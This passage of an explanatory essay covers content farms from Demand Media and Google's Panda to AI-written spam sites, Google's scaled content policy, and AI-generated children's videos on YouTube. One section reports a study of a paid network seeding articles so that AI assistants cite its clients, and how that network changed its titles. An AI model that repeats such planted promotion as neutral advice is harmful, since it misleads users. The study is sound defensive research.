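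A fraudster can now get past all three fixes. He registers a domain one letter away from a supplier's, signs his mail correctly, and has a model write a polite note to the accounts department about a change of bank details. The wording is innocent, the signature matches the domain he registered, and the victim pays by ordinary bank transfer.

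## Search engines and content farms

A *content farm* publishes pages that answer questions people type into search engines, and earns money from the advertisements beside the answers. Unlike spam, its pages reach people who asked for information. They may be legal and contain no fraud, but critics complain that there are enormous numbers of them, that many are poor, and that they push better pages down the results. Google, which sent the farms most of their search visitors, first demoted the sites and much later banned the practice.

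### Articles made to order

The best-known farm belonged to Demand Media, a Californian company that ran the how-to site eHow. Newspapers usually commission an article and hope that advertising will cover the cost, but Demand Media estimated the advertising revenue first, as Poynter (2009), a journalism institute, explained. Its software went through the phrases people were searching for, estimated what advertisers would pay to appear beside each one, and looked for topics on which a new page could rank highly. A freelancer then wrote the article for about $15. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Writing Life* (2010), one freelancer recalled telling her husband that it was like working at McDonald's, "but for writers".

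By the second quarter of 2010, Demand Media was producing over 5,700 articles and videos a day, according to CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*. That rate amounts to about two million a year. The company lost $3 million on revenue of $179 million in the first nine months of 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media IPO prospectus values company at $1.24 billion* (2011). Over a third of its revenue came from a separate business, registering domain names. The articles depended on Google for both advertising revenue and readers. Search Engine Land's *Demand Media's IPO* quotes the company's filing, which attributed 26% of revenue in the first half of 2010 to advertising arrangements with Google, and about 40% of page views to search engines, chiefly Google.

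Demand Media treated articles as investments. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2011, describes how it calculated an internal rate of return for each quarter's articles. This is the annual discount rate at which their advertising revenue, less running costs, equals what they cost to make. A hypothetical article that costs $15 and brings in $6 a year for five years returns about 29% a year. If it loses a fifth of its readers, the return drops to about 18%, and if it loses half, the publisher only recovers the $15.

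Paying people to write also kept farms clear of Google's rule against automatically generated text. That rule suited the spam of the time, which software stitched together from keywords and copied sentences. Demand Media's articles had human authors, copy editors and fact checkers, and went through a plagiarism check. Yet Danny Sullivan of Search Engine Land found three eHow articles on applying for a credit card online, two of them with the same title. Each was worded differently, so a search for copied text would not have flagged them. Sullivan saw no reason to have more than one, except to attract people who typed the question differently.

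### Panda

Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (24 February 2011) announced a ranking change, which became known as Panda, that noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States. Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, two of the engineers responsible, told *Wired* that Google had asked outside raters questions about a sample of sites, such as whether they would trust the site with a credit card number. The engineers then built a classifier that separated the kinds of sites raters liked from those they disliked.

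Google kept the classifier's signals secret so that publishers could not write to fit them. Instead, its *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) listed 23 questions for publishers to ask themselves. Some concerned the writing, such as whether an article had spelling mistakes or covered its topic completely. Another closely matched the content farms' methods: whether a site mass-produced its content or outsourced it to a large number of creators. Google also warned that poor pages on one part of a site could lower the ranking of the whole site. This was a serious threat to eHow, which had over three million articles, because its weak articles could now reduce the number of people who found its good ones.

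As evidence that Panda worked, Google compared the sites it demoted with those that users had blocked through a browser extension. Panda demoted 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. The engineers had not used the blocklist to build Panda, so this was a fair check that it caught sites people disliked, though it didn't measure how many good sites Panda demoted by mistake. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to all English-language searches and began using data on blocked sites in some ranking decisions, so later agreement with the blocklist was no longer independent evidence.

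The farms lost traffic quickly. The head of Associated Content, a farm owned by Yahoo, told Columbia Journalism Review that about two-thirds of its material had fallen in the rankings and a third had risen. Mahalo, which made educational videos, laid off staff. At Demand Media, search referrals fell 20% and eHow's page views fell 12%, according to Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media* (2011). Google searches supplied about 54% of eHow's page views in 2011, so a 20% fall in referrals would account for a drop of about 11% in page views, close to the reported figure.

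By November 2011, Demand Media's shares had lost nearly 69% of their value since the company went public in January. The business was in less trouble than that fall suggests. eHow grew from 25% of company revenue in 2010 to 31% in 2011, and total revenue also rose. Investors probably expected less from the articles the company had yet to commission, since Google had shown that it could cut the return on all of them at once. Demand Media started changing how it produced articles, later moved into selling art and home goods, and renamed itself Leaf Group in November 2016.

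Panda judged a site's quality by surface features because those were what a computer could measure. In 2011, a content farm could not change those features cheaply, since it would have had to pay for better writing on millions of pages. By the scarce-resource test, Panda should have remained effective for as long as decent writing cost money.

### Google's share of the advertising money

Google placed many of the advertisements on the farms' pages and took a cut of the revenue, so critics suspected that it had tolerated the farms for profit. Before Panda, Singhal had told the *Financial Times* that if someone fills an information gap, "it's good for the world", but this did little to reassure the critics.

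Cutts replied in January 2011 that Google acted against sites that broke its guidelines whether or not they carried its ads, and that carrying them did not help a site rank. The revenue figures support him. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) put Demand Media at less than 1% of Google's revenue and noted that Google's whole business depended on the quality of its results. Cutts said in 2016 that Panda had cost Google so much partner revenue that the company had to disclose the loss to investors. He ran Google's webspam team when Panda launched, so he was hardly neutral, but a company protecting its income from content farms would not have launched it.

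The criticism is harder to dismiss when it concerns payment. Google runs both a search engine and an advertising business, so it can demote a page in search results while still paying the page's owner for ads. Demotion hurts a publisher less as articles get cheaper to produce, as the earlier example of the $15 article showed, but a page that earns nothing isn't worth producing however little it costs.

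### The farms without the freelancers

Language models can now do most of the work Demand Media paid freelancers for. They can also write articles that satisfy many of Google's 23 questions at almost no cost, since they rarely make spelling mistakes and can easily cover both sides of a story. Other questions are as hard as ever for a content farm to satisfy, such as whether the site is a recognized authority or contains original reporting.

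NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has counted sites that publish machine-written news with little human oversight and without telling readers. It found 49 in April 2023 and 125 a few weeks later, according to MediaPost's *AI-generated news sites more than double*. The Decoder's *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages* reported a later count of 966. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, gives a total of 3,006 by 17 March 2026. Many of the sites depend on revenue from automated advertising, which places well-known companies' ads on pages those companies have never seen.

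Some of that growth comes from better detection. *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, explains that NewsGuard's analysts found the first sites by searching for stock chatbot phrases. This method could catch only publishers careless enough to leave those phrases in. By 2026, NewsGuard was using a commercial detector from Pangram Labs together with human analysts (NewsGuard, 2026). The Decoder reports that the count doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. A doubling to 3,000 in a year averages about 125 new sites a month, so either the farms had recently multiplied much faster or the new detector was finding old sites. The counts also don't measure how many people read the sites.

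Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured the wider web. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026, and ran AI detectors on the text. Detectors miss some machine-written pages and flag some human ones, so the share they flag needs correcting. In its simplest form, the correction is:

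true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector flags 30% of pages, raises false alarms on 5% of human pages and catches 80% of machine-written ones, the true share of machine-written pages is (30 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or about a third. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation that lets the error rates vary with features such as language, page length and type of site. They estimated false alarm rates from pages published before 2022, when machine-written text was rare, much as Barracuda did with old email.

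An estimated 24% of all pages in the archive, old and new, contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. For new English-language articles alone, the marketing firm Graphite found a steep early rise to about half, then little change from early 2025 to early 2026.

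Neither estimate measures spam. A hairdresser who asks a chatbot to tidy up her opening page counts the same as a farm. There is a hint, though, of what machine writing has failed to buy. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them, which is the idea Google's original ranking method was built on. Machine-written text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites and 11.6% of pages on the most-linked ones, and the two least-linked groups accounted for about four-fifths of the growth. Writing has become cheap, but links from respected sites apparently have not. (The least-linked group also includes most of the world's small businesses and clubs, so the pattern is no measure of how well farms rank.)

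Mass-produced pages were already doing well in search before most AI-generated text existed. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. They looked for affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission when a reader buys something. Only a small portion of product reviews on the web had such links, but the majority of the search results did, and pages that relied on them more tended to have simpler text. Google's updates pushed some of the spam down, but only temporarily. The study measured links and writing style, and a reviewer who earns commission may still give honest advice. But it shows that a decade after Panda, most of the results came from publishers with a financial reason to optimize their pages.

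### From automation to purpose

In March 2024 Google rewrote the rule that the old content farms had avoided by hiring human writers. *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a ban on "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings instead of helping users. The ban covers such content "no matter how it's created".

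The change was smaller than it sounds, because the previous policy had also depended on purpose. It treated automation as spam only if the main aim was to manipulate rankings. Google kept the test of purpose but no longer required the content to be automated, explaining that it could not always tell anymore whether low-quality content came purely from a machine. This made sense because machine authorship was a surface feature and an increasingly unreliable one. The new wording also closed the old gap, since eHow's three credit card articles would be open to challenge even though people wrote them.

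A page's purpose is harder to detect than a spelling mistake. If a travel site used a language model to write a page for each of 5,000 towns, and the pages repeated what other sites already say, Google would probably call it abuse. If the pages contained bus times that nobody else had collected, they would be useful, even though the same software wrote them. Google does not specify how many pages count as "many" or how much value they must add. The examples in its current policy include nonsensical pages full of search keywords, text stitched together from other sites, and groups of sites set up to hide the scale of an operation. A language model eliminates the nonsense and disguises the stitching, so Google is left to look for connections between sites whose operators try to make them appear separate.

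During the first wave of content farms, SEO Book's *Two Diametrically Opposed Google Editorial Philosophies* criticized Google for inferring a publisher's intent from its links but not from its content. The 2024 policy commits Google to inferring intent from both. Its wording can stay the same when a new way of generating content appears, but Google may have to change how it detects violations, so the rule generalizes under the definition used for these cases, though its enforcement may not.

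### The missing denominator

In April 2024 Google said its results contained 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content, more than the 40% reduction it had expected. It credited both the March update and earlier work on its ranking systems, so the figure does not measure the effect of the new policy alone.

Google did not publish how it defined low quality, which searches it sampled, or whether it gave more weight to bad pages at the top of the results. It also did not say how common low-quality results were to begin with. A 45% reduction could be a fall from 20% of results to 11%, which would still leave users with a lot of junk, or a fall from 2% to 1.1%.

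Independent evidence is thin. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) repeated October 2023 searches in March 2024 and found that only 35.7% of the pages returned for a typical query still appeared. The average quality of the sites barely changed, and the study concludes that the three core updates and two spam updates completed while it ran had no large effect on it. Google's reported 45% reduction could still be right, because the study rated whole sites while Google counted content, and an average can hide big changes for some kinds of search. But the study's results alone would not suggest a reduction that large.

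Search quality is also getting harder for outsiders to measure. Researchers and marketing firms collect results in bulk through automated searches, which Google prohibits without its permission, including for checking rankings. According to trade press reports cited in *User First Intelligence* (2026), Google has served altered pages to suspected rank trackers since September 2026. One tracking company said 8% of its pages were affected, and another estimated 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. Researchers who unknowingly collected such pages could mistake the alterations for a change in search quality.

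### Buying a good name

If a farm's new sites rank poorly because nobody links to them, it can use a site that people already link to. Google announced rules against two ways of doing this on the same day as the scaled content policy. In expired domain abuse, somebody buys a lapsed web address and fills it with unrelated pages that benefit from its old reputation. Google's examples include casino content on a former elementary school site. In site reputation abuse, the owner of a respected site lets an outside company publish there, as when a medical site carries a page about the best casinos.

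Both practices existed before 2024, so the new policy did not cause them, but they show that a good reputation had become harder for a site to get than text. A language model can write 10,000 casino reviews in a day, but it cannot give a website ten years of links from schools and hospitals. Sites that have such links can be bought or rented, however, and a struggling publisher may welcome the income.

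Under the site reputation rule, Google's reviewers judge a section's purpose by checking whether it matches the design and quality of the rest of the site, whether it names an author or responsible editor, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. Google states that no single factor is necessary or sufficient. If a business magazine hosts an unsigned article about CBD oils that was copied from a marketplace and can't be reached from the magazine's menus, the article would probably fail. A news site's new cooking section, in which a named freelancer interviews chefs, would probably pass even if it earns affiliate commission. Most of these signs concern who controls the page, but a publisher can fake some of them, for instance by adding a menu link or a plausible byline.

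Enforcement also depends on where the user is. Offending pages can receive a manual penalty outside the European Economic Area, while inside it Google may instead treat the section as separate from the main site and rank it on its own merits. This is milder than a penalty, but it directly targets the borrowed reputation that the outside company was paying for.

### Paid articles in AI answers

Search engines increasingly write an answer and cite a few pages as sources, so companies seeking customers can aim to appear in the answer instead of the list of links. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results, and AI Mode, its conversational search. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the update added no new rules. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms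 spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* shows that Google changed the introductory definition of spam. The definition of scaled content abuse still refers only to search rankings, although Google reserves the right to act against any kind of spam it detects.

In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a business that sells places in such answers. They ordered two articles from a Chinese vendor to promote an invented company, which gave them two accounts known to publish paid material. They then searched three Chinese content platforms for the names of other clients those accounts promoted, which led to more accounts and clients. They counted an account as part of the network only if it showed signs of coordination, such as promoting several clients, sharing titles with other accounts, or posting about a client within a day of at least two others. In a check against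 hand-labelled accounts, 92% of the accounts the method accepted belonged to the network, and it found 92% of the accounts that did.

The network had at least 3,755 accounts. The researchers attributed 466,357 promotional articles to the 1,985 accounts they examined, mostly for ordinary goods such as skincare and supplements. On Bilibili, one of the platforms, the typical account had only nine followers, so the articles depended on search engines and AI assistants to find them.

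In October 2026 the team put buyers' questions to nine Chinese and American assistants. Network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages the answers cited. Adding recognizable copies on other sites raised the share to 7.2%. The highest estimate, 20%, includes any page that mentions a client, even genuine press coverage, so it overstates paid influence. Baidu's assistant was the most exposed, at 22% with copies included, largely because it draws on Baidu's own publishing platform, where the network had accounts. Five months after the policy clarification, the figures for Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode were 3% and 5%, but each amounts to only a handful of pages.

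It is less certain whether the articles help the network's clients. In a separate set of questions, answers named the clients 52% of the time and leading brands 68% of the time, even though most of the clients were obscure. But clients who published more were no more likely to appear, and some had independent coverage. Tang and colleagues therefore describe an association and do not claim that the articles caused the recommendations.

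In March 2026 a national television programme exposed the trade, using ranked product lists as its example. Such lists fell from 50% of the network's Bilibili articles in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common. One bicycle brand kept its ranked lists until September, then dropped most of them within days. Many of the replacements included a warning that rankings and AI answers were misleading, followed by an account of where the brand "really" stood. A filter trained on top-ten lists would have missed most of the new articles. The change may reflect what clients wanted to buy rather than an attempt at evasion, but the motive cannot be determined from titles alone.

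The accounts were easier to recognize by their timing. For the typical smaller client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when an account promoted that client, another account did too, compared with 29.4% if the timing had been random. Such coordination is evidence of purpose regardless of who or what wrote the text, and a platform can look for it in its own records. A vendor that knew about the test could stagger its posts and spread its clients across more accounts. This would make campaigns slower and more expensive to run, although accounts with nine followers are not hard to replace.

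## Disturbing children's videos on YouTube, from 2017 to generative AI

In 2017, internet users gave the name *Elsagate* to the many YouTube videos that looked like children's entertainment but showed violence, sexual situations or frightening medical scenes. Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*, was one of the recurring characters. The producers worked much like content farms, but many viewers were toddlers, who can't read a title, recognize a counterfeit cartoon or look for something better. YouTube introduced a series of fixes between 2017 and 2019. By 2026, journalists and child advocates were complaining about a new wave of children's videos made with generative AI.

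### How the videos reached toddlers

In a genuine episode of *Peppa Pig*, a kindly dentist reassures Peppa, a cartoon pig. In *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, the artist and writer James Bridle (2017) describes an imitation in which the dentist more or less tortures her, after which she turns into a series of Iron Man robots and dances. In other imitations she eats her father or drinks bleach. Some producers filmed adults in Spider-Man and Elsa costumes, often without dialogue, so that the same video worked in any country.

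Bridle's essay explains how a small child could end up watching this. Parents trusted the characters because television companies check what Peppa Pig does before broadcasting it. On YouTube, anyone could upload a Peppa Pig video, and a copy looked much like the original in search results. Uploaders also packed their titles with phrases popular with children. One title began "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs Kids Learn Colors" and went on to mention nursery rhymes. These phrases helped a video appear in search results, in the suggestions column, and in the "up next" slot, which YouTube's autoplay feature plays without anyone choosing it.

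YouTube automatically placed advertisements on the videos and shared the revenue with the uploaders. They could earn large sums because small children watch the same videos over and over. Little Baby Bum, a popular and harmless nursery-rhyme channel, had 13 billion views from 515 videos, an average of about 25 million each, although Bridle doubted that all such counts were genuine. The videos were cheap to make, but not free. A man linked to one channel of counterfeit cartoons told the *New York Times* that a team of about 100 people in Vietnam made its videos.

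Bridle was worried about the gore but thought the larger problem was a system that rewarded endless recombination, and that newspapers were wrong to treat the affair as a failure of YouTube's filters. There were at least 17 million versions of the song "Finger Family", and many channels assembled them from stock animations, soundtracks and lists of keywords. Professional actors had begun to act out the keywords too, which led Bridle to write that "even if you're a human, you have to end up impersonating the machine". Bridle gives examples of disturbing videos but doesn't estimate how common they were, and offers no data for the claim that bots made and watched a huge number of the videos.

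### What YouTube changed

YouTube's measures differed both in how they picked out videos and in what they took away from the uploader.

| Date | Measure | How YouTube picked the videos | What the uploader lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From June 2017 | No advertising on videos of family characters behaving violently or offensively | Characters and theme | Payment |
| November 2017 | Age restriction for family characters in videos with adult themes | Characters and theme | Young viewers |
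| November 2017 | Mass removals and channel closures | Theme, and danger to children on screen | Videos, subscribers and future income |
| February 2019 | No comments on most videos showing minors | Real children on screen | Comments |
| By June 2019 | Fewer recommendations for videos of minors in risky situations | Real children on screen | Reach |
| August 2019 | Removal, not just age restriction, of adult themes aimed at children | Theme, plus words such as "for kids" | The video |
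| January 2020 | No personalized advertising, comments or notifications on videos "made for kids" | The uploader's declaration, backed by software | Some payment and some reach |

On 22 November 2017, *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* (Wright, 2017) reported that YouTube had removed advertising from 3 million videos since June and then from another 500,000, and had closed over 50 channels in the previous week. Five days later, YouTube told BuzzFeed News that it had closed more than 270 accounts, deleted over 150,000 videos, and removed advertising from nearly 2 million videos "masquerading as family-friendly". YouTube evidently counted different things in the two announcements, and it did not say in either how many such videos remained.

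The limits on comments addressed a different problem. *YouTube Hopes to Silence Child Predators by Shuttering Comments* (Newcomb, 2019) reported that paedophiles had been leaving sexual remarks under ordinary videos of children. According to YouTube's *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families*, the company switched off comments on tens of millions of videos and recommended fewer videos of minors in risky situations. Both measures protect children who appear on camera, but they don't address disturbing cartoons. Bridle had blamed the ranking system for spreading those cartoons, yet the only fix in the table that directly changed recommendations was for videos of real children.

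Under the August 2019 rule (YouTube, 2019), a violent cartoon for adults could stay up behind an age restriction, but the same cartoon had to be removed if its title, description or tags included "for kids". Uploaders could avoid removal by leaving those words out. This was a smaller loophole than it looks, because the words brought toddlers and their parents to the video, and uploaders who dropped them lost some of that audience. The rule therefore depended on uploaders having few other ways to reach small children.

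### A privacy settlement that changed what children's videos earn

The "made for kids" system came out of a legal case about data. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels without their parents' consent to show them targeted advertising. In September 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million and to build a way for channel owners to mark videos as directed at children. In *An update on kids and data protection on YouTube*, Wojcicki announced that YouTube would also use software to look for such videos and would turn off comments and notifications on them. Future of Privacy Forum's *MythBusters* points out that the settlement required neither measure.

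The system made all children's videos less profitable, good and bad alike. *COPPAcalypse?*, whose title refers to the privacy law in the case, studied 5,066 leading American channels and compared the change in children's channels after January 2020 with the change in other channels. The children's channels produced 18% less content, the proportion of it that was original fell by 9%, and their views fell by 20%. (The pandemic started soon afterwards, so the comparison works only if lockdowns affected both groups in much the same way.)

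The scarce-resource test would predict this fall in originality. Suppose a hand-drawn cartoon costs $200 and earns $250, while a recombined one costs $5 and earns $20. If revenue falls by 40%, the hand-drawn cartoon loses $50 and the recombined one still makes $7. A general cut in revenue therefore drives out the expensive videos first. The study covers large channels, not the obscure ones behind much of Elsagate, but the large channels were the ones that could afford to make better videos.

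Uploaders also had a reason not to declare a video "made for kids", because the label reduced its earnings. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that Disney agreed to pay $10 million over children's videos it had failed to label correctly. American regulators are much less likely to penalize an anonymous channel run from another country.

### How many disturbing videos were left

Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) made the best measurement of Elsagate in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*. They searched YouTube for 64 phrases from the titles of videos posted on an Elsagate forum, and for 83 phrases from a forum about ordinary cartoons. They added random videos, popular videos, and videos from channels named on the Elsagate forum. They then followed YouTube's top ten recommendations from each video for up to three steps, which gave them about 845,000 more videos.

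Two of the researchers and one of 76 students rated each of about 5,000 videos. After the team dropped the few videos on which all three raters disagreed, 4,797 remained. Of these, 1,513 were suitable for toddlers and 929 were "disturbing", meaning that they targeted toddlers but contained something unsuitable for them. The rest were adult material or harmless videos for older viewers. The definition of "disturbing" was broad, covering scary characters and children hitting each other as well as nudity. The raters agreed only moderately, at 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

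The team trained a classifier on each video's title, tags, thumbnail and statistics, such as its length and number of likes, but not on the video itself. It chose correctly among all four categories 64.0% of the time, and 63.6% of the time with the thumbnail alone. Titles and tags added almost nothing because disturbing and suitable videos shared them. Merging the categories into "appropriate" and "inappropriate" raised accuracy to 84.3%, the figure in the paper's summary. That is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "appropriate" would have been right for 71.9% of the labelled videos.

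Papadamou and colleagues then simulated a toddler's browsing with a program that typed in a search phrase, opened one of the first ten results at random, and followed random recommendations for ten steps. The program did this 100 times for each phrase while the classifier checked every video. When it started from Elsagate phrases stripped of offensive words, leaving phrases such as the names of cartoon characters, 3.5% of the runs included at least one inappropriate video, compared with 1.3% when it started from other children's phrases.

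The true risk was probably higher. The classifier flagged 338 videos during the walks, and the researchers watched them all and found that 84.6%, or about 286, were disturbing. They also watched 300 of the 176,619 videos that the classifier had passed as appropriate, and 1.6% of those were disturbing. At that rate, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, roughly ten times as many as it caught. If these were spread evenly, about one walk in seven would have included one. These estimates are rough because they rest on about five disturbing videos in the sample of 300 and pool every kind of search phrase, including the offensive ones. But even if the estimate of missed videos were three times too high, the classifier would still have missed far more disturbing videos than it caught.

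The walks also cast doubt on the usual claim that recommendations draw children from one disturbing video to the next. Most of the inappropriate videos appeared at the first step, and the number fell as the clicking continued. In the wider collection gathered from Elsagate phrases, about 97% of the recommendations from flagged videos led to appropriate ones. But a real toddler does not click at random, and builds up a viewing history that can change what YouTube suggests.

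By 10 May 2019, 20.5% of the disturbing videos in the labelled set were offline. Uploaders had deleted some of them, and 9.65% of the suitable videos had also disappeared, so YouTube itself probably removed less than 20.5%. The disturbing videos had been uploaded about two and a half years earlier on average. The researchers were still collecting videos in November 2018, a year after the purge, and videos already deleted could not enter the sample. They therefore measured how quickly YouTube dealt with videos the purge had missed, not how much the purge removed.

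By contrast, YouTube reported removing more than 800,000 videos for child safety violations in the first three months of 2019, most of them before they had ten views. Both accounts can be true, because YouTube counted only the videos it had caught.

### The old themes return

Disturbing cartoons came back without generative AI. In March 2021 *Wired* found dozens of grotesque animations aimed at fans of the video games *Minecraft* and *Among Us*, on topic pages that YouTube had recently added. The magazine said this was not a straightforward repeat of Elsagate, because the videos were not on YouTube Kids, the company's separate app for children, and much of the shocking material was confined to thumbnails. The 2017 purge had also closed off many of the more obvious ways of targeting children. In 2022 *Newsweek* found murder, drugs and school shootings in videos that used characters from horror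 games popular with children, and YouTube had not age-restricted any of the videos. Uploaders had moved to new characters and new parts of the site, while the technology for making cartoons stayed much the same.

Generative AI then made the cartoons easier to produce. Android Authority, a technology site, summarizes a later *Wired* investigation into AI-made videos that seemed to target young viewers, with body horror involving the Minions, Thomas the Tank Engine and many cats. The cats are a bigger problem for YouTube than the Minions because the 2017 advertising rule applied to "family entertainment characters". In 2017, a producer who wanted a child's attention had good reason to copy one of those characters. An image generator can supply any number of appealing kittens that belong to no studio and appear on no list of known characters.

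Cute animation also hides violence in videos that may not be meant for toddlers. In August 2026, GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, described AI videos in which cartoon fruit and vegetables tear their enemies apart until the organs come out. Some users had adapted the style to drug cartel or jihadist imagery. A parent glancing at the screen would see bright colours and Pixar-like animation.

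YouTube's rules are worded broadly enough to cover all these videos. As of April 2026, YouTube's published child safety policy banned sexual themes, violence, medical procedures and adult horror characters in any content that targets young children. It did not mention AI, but the ban applied to an AI-generated kitten as well as to a man in a Spider-Man suit. As with Google's ban on scaled content abuse, the rule covers new technology, and the weak point is finding violations. One of the policy's examples of forbidden content is a family-friendly cartoon about injecting needles, and in early 2026 a reporter found an AI video in which someone chases animals with a syringe and they change colour when injected. YouTube deleted the video after the reporter sent it to the company, but similar ones stayed up on the same channel.

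These reports don't show whether disturbing cartoons are more common now than in 2018, because journalists found them by looking for them, as Bridle did. Repeating the simulated browsing with a better classifier would be a fair way to find out.

### Videos that break no safety rule

Lajka found the syringe video while reporting *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, a February 2026 *New York Times* investigation that is mostly about other kinds of videos. These include a horse with two arms and four legs that hatches from an egg during "Old MacDonald", and zoo animals that perform gymnastics beside letters of the alphabet. Many of the channels called themselves educational. The clips often contained garbled text, hardly ever had a story, and lasted no more than about 30 seconds.

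Complaints about AI and children's video often combine two claims: that violent and sexual cartoons have returned, and that toddlers now see far more video that is dull, meaningless or misleading. Bridle described both kinds of video in 2017, but the child safety fixes that followed dealt with the first. A 30-second clip of a giraffe diving into a swimming pool doesn't break the child safety policy, so it makes little sense to blame the Elsagate fixes for allowing it. There were already 17 million versions of "Finger Family" before generative AI, when people assembled them from stock animation.

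The evidence for growth in meaningless video is suggestive but thin. Lajka and colleagues at the newspaper opened a private browser, played videos from popular children's channels, and then scrolled through the short videos YouTube recommended for 15 minutes at a time. Over several weeks, they looked at more than 1,000 videos. The most widely quoted result, that more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI visuals, comes from a single session that began with the song "Wheels on the Bus" from the channel CoComelon. A 15-minute session fits perhaps 30 such clips. In a sample that small, chance alone could move the figure by about 18 percentage points either way, and the uncertainty is even greater because each recommendation depends partly on the ones before it. The investigation shows that a toddler can easily run into a lot of AI video, but the 40% figure is not an estimate of what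 toddlers in general see.

At a July 2026 discussion held by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, one researcher said her laboratory asks parents for links to videos their toddlers have watched, then rates the videos for quality (Brookings, 2026). This is a better source of data than a reporter watching in place of a child. She said computer-made cartoons had always been somewhat "vacuous and mesmerizing", but some had started to become nonsensical. Her observation is about when the change started, and she gave no figure for its size.

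A single person can now do work that used to take a team. One of the creators Lajka interviewed, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan, taught herself to make animated animals and sing-along songs with AI tools, including one from Google, and now does it full time. When Lajka asked her about distracting effects, she said children's television had relied on them for years. She has a point. In *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026), Rachel Franz of Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, says only about 5% of YouTube videos for children under eight are high quality, a figure YouTube disputes. If that is roughly right, most of what AI videos are replacing was poor too.

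### The Fairplay letter and YouTube's replies

On 1 April 2026 Fairplay sent an open letter to the heads of Google and YouTube. Fairplay's *AI-Generated Content for Kids* (2026) argues that AI videos distort young children's sense of reality, overwhelm their ability to learn, and take time away from activities offline. More than 135 organizations signed it, and individual experts brought the number of signatories above 200. (Some coverage turned this into 200 organizations.)

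The coalition wants YouTube to label all AI-generated content, ban it from YouTube Kids, and ban AI videos "made for kids" from the main site. It also wants YouTube to stop recommending AI content to anyone under 18, let parents turn it off, and stop investing in AI content for children. The last demand refers to Animaj, a children's studio that uses AI and is backed by a Google fund.

Nearly all of these demands require YouTube to know which videos are AI-generated, and that is getting harder. Some clips in the newspaper's sample looked so natural that reporters needed detection software to identify them. A ban would also block good videos made with AI while missing bad ones made by hand. But a ban is simpler for a regulator than deciding whether a cartoon is meaningless, which takes judgement. The people who rated videos for Papadamou and colleagues often disagreed even about which ones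 were disturbing.

The campaign's best-known figure is $4.25 million. According to Gioino, Fairplay found that "top AI slop channels" aimed at children had earned more than that in annual revenue. The figure could be the total for several channels, the amount each one earned, or even an estimate for a single channel. One channel earning $4.25 million a year would show that an individual producer can get rich, but split among 50 channels it would be $85,000 each. YouTube does not publish what channels earn, so outsiders have to estimate it from views. Until somebody shows how the figure was calculated, it is best read as evidence that the money is substantial.

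YouTube replied that it holds content on YouTube Kids to high standards and limits AI-generated material there to a small set of high-quality channels. In response to examples from the *New York Times*, it had already ended advertising payments to five channels, barred them from YouTube Kids, and removed three realistic AI videos from the app. Franz called this a "Band-Aid approach" and pointed out that in 2017 the company had removed 150,000 videos without waiting for reporters to name them one by one. The comparison is a little unfair, since the 2017 videos broke rules and most of the new ones do not. Still, YouTube penalized the five channels after a reporter sent them, which makes it hard to believe that it had been looking for them.

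### Who could mistake it for real?

YouTube requires creators to disclose AI content only when it is realistic, which a company spokesperson defined as anything "a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, or event". AI-generated cartoons, including those for toddlers, therefore need no label. Lajka found that creators did not consistently label the realistic videos either.

The rule makes sense for the danger it was written for, such as a fabricated speech by a politician, and viewers don't need a warning that a talking pig is not real. But it fits children's videos badly because whether a clip seems realistic depends on the viewer. An adult knows that giraffes don't dive into swimming pools, however lifelike the water looks, and might reasonably decide that no disclosure is due, but a three-year-old may not know this. The developmental psychologist Rachel Barr told Lajka that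 such clips are confusing because both the giraffe and the pool could be real.

Extending the rule to cartoons would help parents who want to avoid AI video, but only if creators complied. Creators can easily leave the label off, and anonymous channels have little reputation to lose by doing so. A toddler scrolling alone can't read the label. Such a label also describes how a video was made, while parents mostly want to know whether it is any good.

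### Evidence of harm

The claim that AI videos harm children's development rests mainly on expert opinion. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, thinks that meaningless videos only capture attention and that the worst of them could overload a young child. Another psychologist said that children who grow up with improbable but realistic scenes "may" find it harder to recognize fakes later. The American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents to avoid AI-generated and very sensational videos for young children. These judgements are informed by research showing that small children learn best from clear stories, repetition and a slow pace. But Barr acknowledged that few studies have yet examined how short videos affect young children, and one finding Fairplay cites is about adults, who can identify AI-generated content only about half the time.

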